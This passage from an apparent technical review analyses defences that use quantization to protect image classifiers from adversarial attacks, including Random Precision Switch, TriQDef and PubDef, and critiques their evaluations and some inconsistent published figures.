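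The gain shrinks to about seven points against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but is as high as 24 points against Bandits. Bandits estimates gradients by querying the network, and Fu and colleagues take its failure as evidence that gradient masking isn't responsible for their results. But switching precision also makes the network's outputs vary between queries. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that randomness makes such attacks less useful for testing a defence. The Bandits figures suggest that this happened here, since raising the maximum perturbation from 8/255 to 12/255 lowered the full-precision network's accuracy by 14 points but the switching network's by only one.

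### Attacks that allow for the switching

An attacker who knows the set of precisions can look for a change that works against all of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that even a huge number of random choices may give little protection, because a change that works for a moderate number of them often works for the rest. Random Precision Switch has so few choices that the attacker can include every one in the search.

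Fu and colleagues tried this with E-PGD, which averages the network's output over all the precisions and uses the gradient of that average at each step. On CIFAR-10, E-PGD reduced the switching network's robust accuracy from 65.2% under the ordinary attack to 60.1%, still above the full-precision network's 51.2%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced robust accuracy from 41.7% to 37.6%, compared with 28.0% at full precision.

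E-PGD accounts for the randomness correctly. The designers of another random defence, which blends each image with others chosen at random, instead averaged the results of several separate attacks and reported about 57% accuracy. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that a 50-step attack that ran the whole blending process at every step cut this to 43.9%, almost the same as the undefended network's 42.5%.

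But AutoAttack was stronger than E-PGD in Fu and colleagues' own paper. It left the switching network at 54.6% accuracy, even though it chose the precision at random. An attack that uses more information about a defence should normally do better than one that uses less. The obvious next test is to combine AutoAttack with averaging over the precisions, which Fu and colleagues don't report. Averaging the signs of the gradients, as Ravikumar and colleagues did with voting networks, might also help if one precision dominates the average.

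The remaining advantage over the full-precision network may be real, since the switching network was also trained differently. Lucas and colleagues removed the randomness from three other random defences and found that much of their robustness remained. One of these defences adds noise to an image and then cleans the image with a second model. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise each time, 67% with the same noise every time, and 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns. A similar comparison for Random Precision Switch would fix the precision in advance and let the attacker know it.

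### Repeated tries

Random switching gives the attacker a new chance with every query. Suppose a network has five equally likely precisions, and an attack succeeds 60% of the time when it meets the precision it was made for and 35% of the time otherwise. Its overall success rate is

0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.40

If the attacker submits three inputs and each has an independent 40% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

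1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

Submitting the same attacked image three times doesn't usually work this well. The precision is chosen at random each time, but whether the image fools the model at a given precision is fixed. Some images fool the model at all five precisions and others at none, so resubmitting them makes no difference.

For example, suppose 20% of attacked images fool all five precisions, 50% fool two of the five, and 30% fool none. The average success rate is still 40%. After three tries, all of the first group and 78% of the second have succeeded at least once, or 59% of all images. More tries can't raise the total above 70%. With an average success rate of 40%, the highest possible total after three tries with the same image is 78%, which occurs when every image has the same 40% chance.

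Lucas and colleagues call this advantage the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until they get it. They tested it on a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. As the attacker made more tries, the random version became less robust than one that used the same noise every time, even with 100 noisy copies in each vote.

A company could remove the benefit of resubmitting an image by calculating the precision from the image and a secret key, so that the model always processes the same image at the same precision. But an attacker could then change one pixel slightly to have the precision chosen again. Limiting the number of queries and treating a changed answer as a warning would both help more. Retries also matter less where one failed attempt has serious consequences, such as a fraud investigation.

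### When the low-precision copy is public

The switching network stores one set of weights and rounds it to each precision, so a released copy reveals a lot about the other versions. An attacker with an eight-bit copy can round it further to approximate the four- to seven-bit versions. The copy also closely approximates the nine- to 16-bit versions, because their weights differ from its weights by at most about half an eight-bit step, plus their own smaller rounding error. A four-bit copy differs more from the higher-precision versions, but the attacker can generate many plausible sets of original weights by moving each weight at random within its rounding interval, and attack all of them together.

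The copy may lack the batch-normalisation statistics for the other precisions. The attacker can estimate them by running similar images through each simulated version and recording the mean and spread of the activations. These estimates will be less accurate if the training images are private. Crafting an attack across several bit-widths can make it transfer better, as shown by earlier attacks that alternated between precisions.

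Releasing a copy at one of the precisions the service uses can also let an attacker succeed by repeating queries. Suppose the service picks at random among 13 precisions and an attack works only on the released one. Each query has a one in 13 chance of reaching that precision, so ten queries have a 55% chance of at least one success. The company can avoid this by removing the released precision from the set the service uses. Fu and colleagues note that attacks made at a precision outside the set are less effective than those made at a precision within it.

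Switching also means that most answers would come from versions with fewer than 16 bits, and with the default set about five in 13 would come from versions with eight or fewer. If the company kept the higher precision for its quality, this defeats much of the purpose. It could instead use the same training method but always serve the 16-bit version and release the four-bit one. Fu and colleagues' grids suggest that training with random precisions and separate statistics would make attacks on the released copy less likely to transfer. Their summary results combine all pairs of precisions, so there is no separate figure for attacks from low precision to high.

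The voting filter from 2019 reveals less, because its five networks were trained separately and a copy of one doesn't contain the others. An attacker who knows the design could still train five similar networks on similar data and attack them all at once. An attack that averaged the outputs of EMPIR's real networks left it with almost no accuracy. If the released copy is one of EMPIR's three voters, an attacker would have one real network and could imitate the other two. This attack would probably do worse, but it would need to fool only two of the three voters, including the one the attacker can fully access.

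### Hardware and repeatable answers

Random Precision Switch saves energy only on a chip that runs efficiently at many precisions. Fu and colleagues compared two existing designs, Bit Fusion and Stripes. Bit Fusion builds larger multiplications from 2-bit blocks. It is fast at two, four and eight bits, but it must run a five-bit network at eight bits, and it slows down above eight bits because it uses each multiplier four times. Stripes processes numbers bit by bit, so it can use any precision, but it is slower than Bit Fusion at low ones. The circuits that combine partial results take up 67% of the multiplier area in Bit Fusion and about 61% in a design that works bit by bit.

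Their own design cuts this share to about 40%. In simulations, it processed 1.4 to 2.9 times as many inputs per second as Bit Fusion and 1.2 to 4.6 times as many as Stripes. A company without such a chip could simulate the rounding on ordinary processors, but that would take as much computing as running the model at high precision, plus some extra for the rounding.

The service must also store enough information to produce every precision. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nearly Lossless Adaptive Bit Switching* that earlier switchable networks stored either a large 32-bit model or a smaller, less accurate eight-bit one. They developed a rounding method that lets a network switch between precisions using a single stored integer model. This reduces the storage needed for switching, but anyone who obtained that model could produce every precision the service uses.

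Random switching makes errors hard to reproduce. A user who sends the same image twice may get different answers, and an engineer investigating a complaint must know which precision produced the answer. Recording the precision with each answer would give the engineer that information, but it wouldn't help a customer who needs consistent results. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness in defences where possible, and testing a fixed version of any defence that uses it. Voting gives the same answer every time, unless it breaks ties at random, but it requires running several networks for every input.

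Bernhard, Sen, Ravikumar and Fu and their colleagues all tested image classifiers, and applying these defences to a language model raises further problems. A voting system needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded replies agree, because even small differences between precisions can change an early word and everything after it. With random switching, the company would have to decide whether to pick a precision once per reply or again for each word. People already ask chatbots to regenerate replies, so an attacker's repeated tries would be hard to distinguish from normal use.

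## TriQDef: training the precisions to differ

Voting and random switching rely on the differences that rounding happens to leave between precisions. In *TriQDef*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) proposed deliberately training the precisions to differ, so that an attack made at one bit-width should fail at the others. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026) published a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In their tests, the method more than halved the success of adversarial patches. But they do not separately report how well patches made on the low-precision networks work against the 32-bit network, which is the case that matters when a company releases a low-precision network and serves the 32-bit one.

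### Patches that work at several precisions

A patch attack pastes a small square over an image and leaves the rest alone:

x_adv = x × (1 − M) + P × M

Here x is the clean image, P is the patch, and M is a mask that equals 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can use any colours inside the patch, so the limit is on its area rather than on the change to each pixel. Most of the CIFAR-10 tests used patches of 6 × 6 pixels, which cover 3.5% of the image.

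The main attack, LAVAN, trains a patch on randomly chosen images and pastes it in a different place each time, so the finished patch works on many images and in many positions (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2024, *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*). Another attack, GAP, also rotates and resizes the patch during training. In the 2024 tests, GAP had to make the network choose one particular wrong class, which is harder than making it choose just any wrong class.

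The table shows how often patches made on a 32-bit ResNet-56 fooled that network and its quantized versions on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVAN | 86.43% | 83.24% | 76.22% | 73.08% |
| GAP | 84.40% | 56.69% | 54.22% | 47.91% |

The LAVAN patch still succeeded about 70% of the time against the two-bit network when rotated by 30 degrees or shifted by 18 pixels. Rounding can erase a change of 3/255 in a pixel, but a patch changes the activations beneath it by much more than a rounding step. Guesmi and colleagues found strong activations at the patch's position even at two bits.

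These patches were made on high-precision models and tested on low-precision ones. Guesmi and colleagues give only a few figures for the opposite direction, in a comparison of training methods. Patches of 8 × 8 pixels made at four bits fooled an ordinary full-precision network 89.92% of the time, and 10 × 10 patches made at two bits fooled it 91.18% of the time. Other patches of the same two sizes succeeded 88.17% and 92.33% of the time. If these figures are right, making patches on a low-precision copy barely reduces an attacker's success rate. However, Guesmi and colleagues also report 89.92% for 8 × 8 patches made at 32 bits, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

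The same comparison includes patch-based adversarial training, which cut the success rate of 8 × 8 patches like those used in training to 40.39% at full precision. Patches of the same size made at four bits still succeeded 62.10% of the time. TriQDef was meant to close this gap.

### A second way to compare gradients

Guesmi and colleagues found that the gradients of their 32-bit network and its low-bit versions had cosine similarities of only 0.05 to 0.06. Patches transferred anyway, so they looked for a similarity that cosine similarity doesn't capture. They treated the gradients as images and compared their edges.

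One measure is edge overlap, which is the area where both pictures have an edge, divided by the area where at least one does. The other compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides each picture into small cells, records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction, and takes the cosine similarity of the two resulting lists.

| Networks compared | Ordinary cosine | Edge overlap | Edge-orientation similarity |
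|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit and 5-bit | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| 32-bit and 4-bit | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 32-bit and 2-bit | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 5-bit and 4-bit | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 4-bit and 2-bit | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Guesmi and colleagues argue that the high values in the last column explain why patches transfer. But those values hardly change from pair to pair, even when one pair's ordinary cosine is five times another's. The lists being compared have no negative entries, so even unrelated lists would score well above zero. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, for example, have a cosine of about 0.75. The researchers give no figure for unrelated gradients, so a score of 0.8 may mean very little.

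Edge overlap is slightly better evidence. If the strongest 15% of pixels in each picture count as edges, two unrelated pictures would overlap by about 0.08, but the measured values are 0.14 or more. The ordinary cosines are also above the level expected by chance (about 0.018 for CIFAR-10). In the 2024 study, Guesmi and colleagues measured higher cosines for patch attacks, 0.28 between 32 and 8 bits and 0.13 between 32 and 5 bits.

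They also compared the networks' internal activations on patched images. In the two deepest layers they examined, edge overlap was at least 0.99 among the five-, four- and two-bit networks, but only 0.27 to 0.45 between those networks and the 32-bit one. This matches the results of Yang and colleagues, whose networks of five bits and below behaved similarly to one another. The low overlap fits poorly with the theory behind TriQDef, because the 32-bit network already differed from the others and its patches still fooled them.

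### The three parts of the training

In the 2026 version, the network uses one set of weights at every precision. At 32 bits, it uses them unrounded. To run at eight, five, four or two bits, it rounds the weights and its activations, with separate rounding scales for each bit-width.

The feature penalty makes the network's activations on patched images differ between precisions. For each pair of bit-widths i and j, and for each chosen layer, it adds

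0.5 × overlap(E_i, E_j) + 1.0 × cosine(H_i, H_j)

where E is a map of the edges in the layer's activations and H is the list of edge directions. Training needs a smooth measure, so each position in E gets a value between 0 and 1 that rises steeply around the 85th percentile of edge strength. The overlap is then

overlap(A, B) = 2 × Σ(A × B) / (ΣA + ΣB)

If two maps have 15 edge pixels each and share 12 of them, the overlap is 24/30, or 0.8. If they share only 3, it is 0.2. The penalty falls as the maps from different precisions share fewer edge pixels.

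The gradient penalty applies the same formula to the gradient of the loss with respect to the patched image. An attacker uses this gradient to improve a patch, so the penalty is meant to make a patch designed for one precision useless at another. The complete training objective is

total loss = clean loss + patched loss + 0.8 × feature penalty + 0.5 × gradient penalty

The clean and patched losses measure classification errors, averaged over the bit-widths in use. The patches come from a collection made in advance on a full-precision model. The formula in the 2025 version has no patched loss, but the text mentions adversarial training, and the main results are the same in both versions. Ordinary training on patches therefore probably contributed to all of those results.

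Training at two bits from the start is unstable, so the third part brings in the low precisions gradually. Training begins at 32 and eight bits and adds five, four and two bits later, after a short calibration to set each one's rounding scales. The whole procedure took 1.47 times as long as ordinary quantization-aware training on CIFAR-10 and 1.60 times as long on ImageNet. It adds no overhead after training, because the network runs once, at the precision the user has chosen.

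### Success rates after training

The table gives LAVAN's success rates against ResNets on CIFAR-10. Lower rates mean a stronger defence. "Unseen" patches have a size, position or source bit-width that was not used in training. The last row shows QADT-R, the patch defence that Guesmi and colleagues proposed in March 2025 in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*.

| Training | Seen, 32-bit | Seen, 2-bit | Unseen, 32-bit | Unseen, 2-bit |
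|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-based adversarial training | 51.4% | 39.7% | 77.2% | 65.3% |
| Double-Win Quant | 87.9% | 76.4% | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| TriQDef | 32.4% | 26.2% | 35.6% | 27.3% |
| QADT-R | 28.5% | 19.3% | 30.1% | 21.0% |

Double-Win Quant did no better than an undefended network. It trains on small changes spread over the whole image, which gives little reason to expect it to protect against patches. TriQDef kept nearly all its protection on unseen patches, while patch-based adversarial training lost about 26 points.

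TriQDef gave the least protection to the 32-bit network, the version a company would serve. PatchAttack, which builds patches by trial and error instead of from gradients, fooled the network 43.2% of the time at 32 bits and 20.7% at 2 bits. On ImageNet, unseen LAVAN patches succeeded 37.1% of the time at 32 bits and 30.7% at 2 bits.

Guesmi and colleagues report that TriQDef reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. On CIFAR-10, TriQDef and ordinary quantization-aware training both reached 89.4% at 32 bits. At two bits, TriQDef reached 75.8%, compared with 78.2% for ordinary quantization-aware training.

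### Whether the differences provide the protection

TriQDef combines training on patches, training at several precisions, and two penalties for similarity between precisions, one on features and one on gradients. Guesmi and colleagues tested the penalties by removing one at a time. The success rate of seen patches at 32 bits rose from 32.4% to 65.2% without the feature penalty, and to 43.2% without the gradient penalty. They did not test a network with neither penalty, which would show how much the patches and the mix of precisions achieve alone.

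The 65.2% is also higher than the 51.4% for patch-based adversarial training. Both networks trained on patches, so the gradient penalty may do harm when used alone, or the two training runs may have differed in some other way.

QADT-R's results make it harder to credit TriQDef's protection to its penalties. QADT-R has the opposite aim of teaching the network features that stay the same at every bit-width, although it also adds random noise to the training gradients. LAVAN still succeeded less often against QADT-R than against TriQDef. An even simpler method from Guesmi and colleagues in 2024 trained a ResNet-20 on varied patches made under simulated rounding, with no similarity penalty. It cut the success rate of 10 × 10 patches at 32 bits from 87.29% to 21.3%. TriQDef left the same type of network with a rate of 30.24% against smaller patches, which are normally weaker. The tests may not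 match in every detail, and neither version of *TriQDef* compares the method with these two earlier defences. Varied training patches might provide most of the protection without any effort to make the precisions differ.

Stronger penalties did not help either. When Guesmi and colleagues raised both penalty weights to 1.0, the 32-bit network's accuracy fell from 54.86% to 42.1% on patched images and from 85.2% to 80.7% on clean images. They suggest, plausibly, that such strong penalties make training unstable, but that leaves no evidence that making the precisions differ more makes them safer.

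Guesmi and colleagues report the networks' similarities only for networks trained without the penalties. Measuring them again after training with the penalties would show whether the penalties worked as intended. Their pictures of which image regions influence the finished networks' answers look much alike at 32, five, four and two bits. They present this as a sign that the networks still recognise objects properly, but it also means that the networks still depend on the same parts of the image.

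### Patches from a released copy

The main results do not isolate transfer from low precision to high, because Guesmi and colleagues average each success rate over patches of different sizes, positions and source bit-widths. The 35.6% success rate for unseen patches at 32 bits could, for example, be the average of 20% for patches from high-precision networks and 51.2% for an equal number of patches from low-precision networks. A company with a public four-bit copy of its model would need only the second figure.

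The source of the test patches also matters. The training patches came from a full-precision model. If the test patches also came from ordinary networks, they represent an attacker who does not have the released copy. An attacker who has it would make patches on a network that shares weights with the served model. Researchers could test this case by making patches on TriQDef's own four-bit network and trying them on its 32-bit network. If these patches succeeded much less often than patches made directly on the 32-bit network, that would be good evidence for the method.

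They would also need an adaptive attack. The gradient penalty rewards differences between gradients, and noise also makes gradients differ, so some of the apparent protection could be gradient masking. The 2026 version describes a suitable attack, which picks a bit-width at random at each step so that the finished patch works at all of them. This resembles the averaging attack that Fu and colleagues used on random switching. Guesmi and colleagues say it is for "adaptive settings" but report no results from it, and the supplement to the 2025 version contains no adaptive attack.

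PatchAttack needs no gradients, so it could in principle expose gradient masking. But in one test, Guesmi and colleagues made the patches on a 32-bit model and transferred them to the five-bit one, without adjusting them to the five-bit model. They also report no TriQDef results for attacks that change every pixel slightly, the type used in most other studies of transfer between precisions.

An attacker with a TriQDef copy could also try to undo the training by retraining the copy without the penalties, then make patches on the result. Li and colleagues found that retraining a robust network on clean images removed its robustness, and in Hao and colleagues' work, attackers trained full-precision stand-ins from a quantized copy. It is unknown whether retraining a TriQDef copy would move its gradients back towards those of the served model.

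### Figures that conflict

Some of the published numbers are probably wrong. When Guesmi and colleagues removed the feature penalty, the success rates for seen and unseen patches were identical to the decimal at all four bit-widths on both datasets. Eight exact matches are very unlikely in separate tests, so someone probably copied one set of results over the other. It is therefore unclear how the network performs on unseen patches without this penalty. Without the gradient penalty, unseen patches on ImageNet succeeded less often than seen ones (42.6% against 48.6% at 32 bits), which is the reverse of what normally happens.

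The clean accuracy of 85.2% for a 32-bit ResNet-34 on ImageNet is also puzzling. It should fall between the accuracies Nagel and colleagues reported for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which were about 70% and 76%. A possible explanation comes from the supplement to the QADT-R paper by Guesmi and colleagues, where the ImageNet experiments used 1,000 selected validation images that may have been easier than average.

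But the number has a second problem. TriQDef's four clean accuracies for ImageNet are 85.2%, 78.1%, 75.1% and 72.5%, and exactly the same four appear for CIFAR-10 in the tests of different penalty weights. The main results give higher accuracies for CIFAR-10, starting at 89.4%. The attack results suggest which set is correct. If the success rate counts only images that the network got right before the attack, then the accuracies from the penalty tests give

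1 − 54.86 / 85.2 ≈ 0.356

for the 32-bit network, which is the published 35.6% for unseen patches. The other three bit-widths also agree to within about 0.1 points. The CIFAR-10 network that resisted the patches therefore seems to have had a clean accuracy of 85.2%, not 89.4%. That would put the cost of TriQDef at four to seven points, depending on the bit-width, instead of the "around 2%" that Guesmi and colleagues report.

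Some of the comparisons with other defences have similar faults. For patch-based adversarial training on ImageNet, one table gives 53.4% and 37.1% as attack success rates for a ResNet-34, and another gives the same figures as robust accuracies for a ResNet-50, even though a defence should lower the first measure and raise the second. For patch-based adversarial training and Double-Win Quant on CIFAR-10, *TriQDef* gives the same results at five bits that the QADT-R paper gives at eight bits.

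The GAP results changed as well. In 2024, Guesmi and colleagues listed success rates for VGG-19 of 52.04% at eight bits, 48.90% at four and 64.24% at two. The 2025 version of *TriQDef* lists the same three numbers for VGG-16, but in a different order: 64.24% at eight bits, 52.04% at four and 48.90% at two. The 2024 results suggest that rounding to two bits can make a network easier to fool than rounding to eight, while the 2025 results suggest the opposite.

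QADT-R's figures are no more reliable. In the main CIFAR-10 results, LAVAN's success falls from 28.5% at 32 bits to 19.3% at two bits, but in the tests that remove one component at a time, the complete method's figure rises from 24.8% to 31.3%. If the second set is correct, QADT-R's apparent lead over TriQDef at two bits disappears.

### Agreement on ordinary images

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a copy gives the same answer as the served model, because two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. In TriQDef's main CIFAR-10 results, the 32-bit network was right on 89.4% of clean images and the four-bit network on 78.2%, so both could be right on anywhere from 67.6% to 78.2% of the images. Guesmi and colleagues do not report how often the networks agreed, although measuring this only requires running both on the same test images.

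Parts of TriQDef's design should help the precisions make the same predictions. The penalties apply only to patched images, and every precision learns from the same correct labels. The feature penalty acts only on the early and middle layers, so the final layers can still reach the same prediction from different features. But the precisions share weights, so a change that separates them on patched images can also change their behavior on clean ones. Hao and colleagues found that even ordinary retraining made a quantized copy and its original disagree more often.

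### Why rounding a finished model is not enough

TriQDef works by changing the weights that all the precisions share, including the unrounded weights in the 32-bit network. By contrast, rounding a finished model does not change the served version.

Rounding software could in principle set the copy's values so that its gradients differ from the original's. But Egashira and colleagues had to use training to make a model and its copy differ in just one behaviour, and making them differ in their general vulnerability would be harder. Guesmi and colleagues include eight bits in TriQDef's training but report no attack results at that precision, which is among the most common for released copies.

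A company that already has a trained model would therefore have to train it again and replace the version it serves. Guesmi and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 120 on ImageNet, which would take a great deal of computation for a very large model. A variation that needs less computation would keep the served model fixed and train only the copy, penalizing it for resembling the served model. This would be useful only if no faithful copy was already public. It would also directly test the idea behind TriQDef. The served model would not be trained on patches, so if patches made on the copy failed against it more often than patches made on an ordinary copy, the reason would have to be the difference between the two networks.

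## Training the served model on attacks made against its released copies

Training only the copy has had mixed results. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) describes fine-tuning eight-bit copies of image classifiers with a penalty for gradients similar to the original's. On CIFAR-10, ten-step attacks computed on a fine-tuned copy did 31% as much damage to the original as direct attacks, compared with 100% for a copy without this fine-tuning. On ImageNet, attacks computed on a fine-tuned copy did 91% as much damage as direct attacks.

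A company that has already released a faithful copy can't use this defence, but it knows exactly which model the attacker has. It can attack that copy itself and train the served model to classify the attacked inputs correctly. Researchers have tested this idea with other public models, but apparently no one has published a test with quantized copies of the served model.

### The threat from an eight-bit copy

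Hong and colleagues rounded trained 32-bit ResNet50 classifiers to eight bits, attacked the copies with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tried the same attacks on the originals. For comparison, they also tried attacks made against separately trained 32-bit ResNet50s. The table gives the damage to the originals as a share of the damage from attacking them directly.

| Source | CIFAR-10, one step | CIFAR-10, ten steps | ImageNet, one step | ImageNet, ten steps |
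|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Separately trained network | 17% | 66% | 34% | 74% |

Rounding to eight bits did not reduce the attacker's success, but separate training reduced it a lot. The 66% is close to the 2019 figure for the separately trained four-bit network, which again suggests that separate training, rather than rounding, limited transfer to that network.

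Ordinary retraining doesn't do much to stop attacks from transferring between a model and its retrained copy. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, then tried attacks made against the fine-tuned model on the original. One-step attacks did 54% as much damage as attacks made directly against the original, but ten-step attacks did nearly 100% as much. Fine-tuning the served model on clean images would probably protect it no better.

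### Ensemble adversarial training

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) introduced training on attacks against other models to fix a flaw in a form of adversarial training that takes little compute. That form trained a model on one-step attacks against itself, and the model could lower its training loss by making its own gradients misleading, a case of gradient masking. An Inception v3 classifier trained this way misclassified 26.6% of images when the attack used its own gradients, but 36.3% when the attack came from a different network, Inception v4.

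Ensemble adversarial training alternates between images made by attacking the current model and images made by attacking trained models whose weights stay fixed. Updates to the current model can't weaken the attacks on the fixed models, so the current model has to learn to classify those images correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with attacks from three networks left out of training, using a perturbation budget of 16/256. Under the worst of these attacks, an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 misclassified 44.4% of images. One-step adversarial training reduced this to 34.5%, and ensemble adversarial training reduced it to 27.0%. The ensemble method raised the error on clean images only from 19.6% to 20.2%, but many-step attacks using the model's own gradients still defeated it.

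### Training against public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a defence against an attacker who can download any public model for the same task and attack it with known methods. The attacker can't train or fine-tune a model, or send the served model the many queries that a query-based attack needs.

PubDef trains one model to minimise

loss = L(x) + Σ π_i × L(x_i)

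where L(x) is the loss on a clean image, x_i is the same image attacked with the i-th combination of source model and method, and π_i is the weight given to that combination. A simpler version, which worked about as well, picks one combination at random at each training step.

In a small test by Sitawarin and colleagues, one model trained against four sources did better than four models each trained against a different source. If the defender picks randomly among the four models and the attacker picks among the sources, both using the best possible mix, accuracy is 73.0%. The single model had at least 90.4% accuracy against each source.

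How the source models were trained mattered most in choosing them. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted public models into four groups by training: ordinary, adversarial with a limit on the change to each pixel, adversarial with a limit on the total length of the change, and training to cope with corrupted images. They first picked one source from each group, choosing the most robust where that applied. They then checked every public model and replaced a source if attacks made on another model in its group did more damage. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they used three groups, because they found hardly any public models trained with the length limit.

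The tests used 264 attacks on each defended model, one for each combination of 24 public source models and 11 attack methods. Training used only three or four source models and one method, projected gradient descent. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
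| Adversarial training on its own gradients | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef also performed well against attacks that used source models and attack methods not used in its training. Including these attacks in the evaluation lowered worst-case accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet.

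The protection was much weaker when training left out a whole group of sources. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst attack fell from 88.6% to 60.1% without a source trained with the length limit, and to 56.9% without one trained on corrupted images. In both cases, the worst attack came from the missing group. Leaving out the ordinary source lowered accuracy by only about five points.

None of the sources was a quantized copy of the defended model. The CIFAR-100 list includes a network labelled "Binary", which suggests one-bit weights, but it was a separate public model. It is therefore unknown whether quantized copies would behave like the ordinary sources, which were easy to cover, or like a group left out of training.

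Sitawarin and colleagues also tried an approach closer to TriQDef's, in which they kept the public models fixed and trained the defended model to have different gradients from them. The defended model reached 49.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the worst attack and 86.1% on clean images, both far below PubDef's results. If the same holds for quantized copies, a company would do better to train on the attacks than to train for different gradients.

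### A test on Gmail's file classifier

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of this defence in a working product. Google had released Magika, a network that identifies file types, and Gmail used the same weights to help choose which malware scanner should examine an attachment. The released copy was thus identical to the served model, not a quantized version of it.

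Nasr and colleagues trained a private model on clean files and on files attacked using the released model, which had the same architecture. The private model became more robust to attacks that stayed within the byte limit used in training, but attacks that changed more bytes succeeded nearly every time. Its accuracy on clean files fell from 99% to 97% when the training attacks could change up to ten bytes, and to below 90% when they could change up to 15.

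They dropped this defence and worked with Google engineers to deploy another, which scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. PubDef lost little clean accuracy in its image tests, but their result suggests that it may lose more on other kinds of data.

### Attacks from a two-bit network on hardened models

Yang and colleagues tested their Quantization Aware Attack, which is built on a two-bit network, against five adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, three of them trained with ensemble adversarial training. The source model was a ResNet-34, and the perturbation budget was 16/255. The table gives average success rates for two base attacks, MIM and CIM. CIM extends MIM by using altered versions of the image, such as resized or dimmed ones, to find changes that transfer better.

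| Base attack and source | All five targets | Three ensemble-trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| MIM, 32-bit | 23.3% | 22.0% |
| MIM, Quantization Aware Attack | 34.6% | 33.1% |
| CIM, 32-bit | 73.8% | 72.6% |
| CIM, Quantization Aware Attack | 82.6% | 80.9% |

Against the ensemble-trained models, using the quantized source raised MIM's success rate by 11.1 percentage points and CIM's by 8.3. Replacing MIM with CIM raised the success rate far more, by about 50 points with either source. In 2017, the strongest transferred attack had made the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 misclassify only 27.0% of images. CIM fooled that type of model 65.2% of the time from a 32-bit source and 74.1% with the Quantization Aware Attack.

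These figures show that a defence can look strong until someone invents a better attack. They are weaker evidence about a model trained on attacks from its own quantized copies, because the attacks used in ensemble training came only from full-precision networks and the source model had a different architecture from the targets.

*David and Goliath* reports that no training-based defence, including ensemble adversarial training, reduced transfer between small networks. Those attacks were made on high-precision models and used against low-precision ones, so the result may not apply to a high-precision target.

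### Applying the method to eight-, four- and two-bit copies

A company could adapt PubDef to its own releases as follows. This is a proposal, not a tested method.

1. Make the eight-, four- and two-bit copies from the current model, or collect the ones already released.
2. Attack each copy on every training image, using the straight-through estimator where activations are rounded. PubDef used ten steps and four random starting points.
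3. Attack versions of the copies that an attacker could easily make, such as a two-bit copy fine-tuned for the Quantization Aware Attack or a four-bit copy adversarially trained for a few passes.
4. Train the served model on clean images and on attacks drawn at random from all these sources. Add a few unrelated public models, since an attacker can use those too.
5. Test the result with attack methods, budgets and altered copies that were not part of the training, and check how often it agrees with the released copies on clean inputs.
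6. Serve the new model, but do not release a copy of it.

The last step matters because a copy of the hardened model would expose its remaining weaknesses. Hong and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on attacks against itself and then made smaller copies. Attacks built on the quantized and pruned copies (pruning removes some of the weights) still did 80% to 100% as much damage to the original as direct attacks did. The training still helped, because direct attacks do less damage to a robust model. But direct attacks cut the accuracy of a model trained with PubDef to zero, so a faithful copy could undo nearly all of its protection.

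The company may not need to train equally on attacks against all three bit-widths. Attacks on an eight-bit copy should resemble attacks on the old served model. The networks of five bits and below that Yang and colleagues tested shared most of their weaknesses. If the company makes its four- and two-bit copies by similar retraining, many attacks on one may also work on the other. If it only rounds the weights, the four-bit copy may be more like the eight-bit copy than the two-bit one.

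The cost would be moderate compared with ordinary adversarial training. Let T be the time for one pass of adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that preparing attacks from four sources takes 16T and that each later training pass takes 0.2T. For three copies and 50 passes, that gives

12T + 50 × 0.2T = 22T

compared with 50T for adversarial training. Each altered copy in step 3 would add about 4T, plus the time to train it. These estimates are for image classifiers trained from scratch.

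### Attackers who retrain the copy

PubDef assumes that the attacker can't fine-tune a model, but someone with a copy, suitable images and a GPU can do so. The Quantization Aware Attack needs only one extra pass over the training data.

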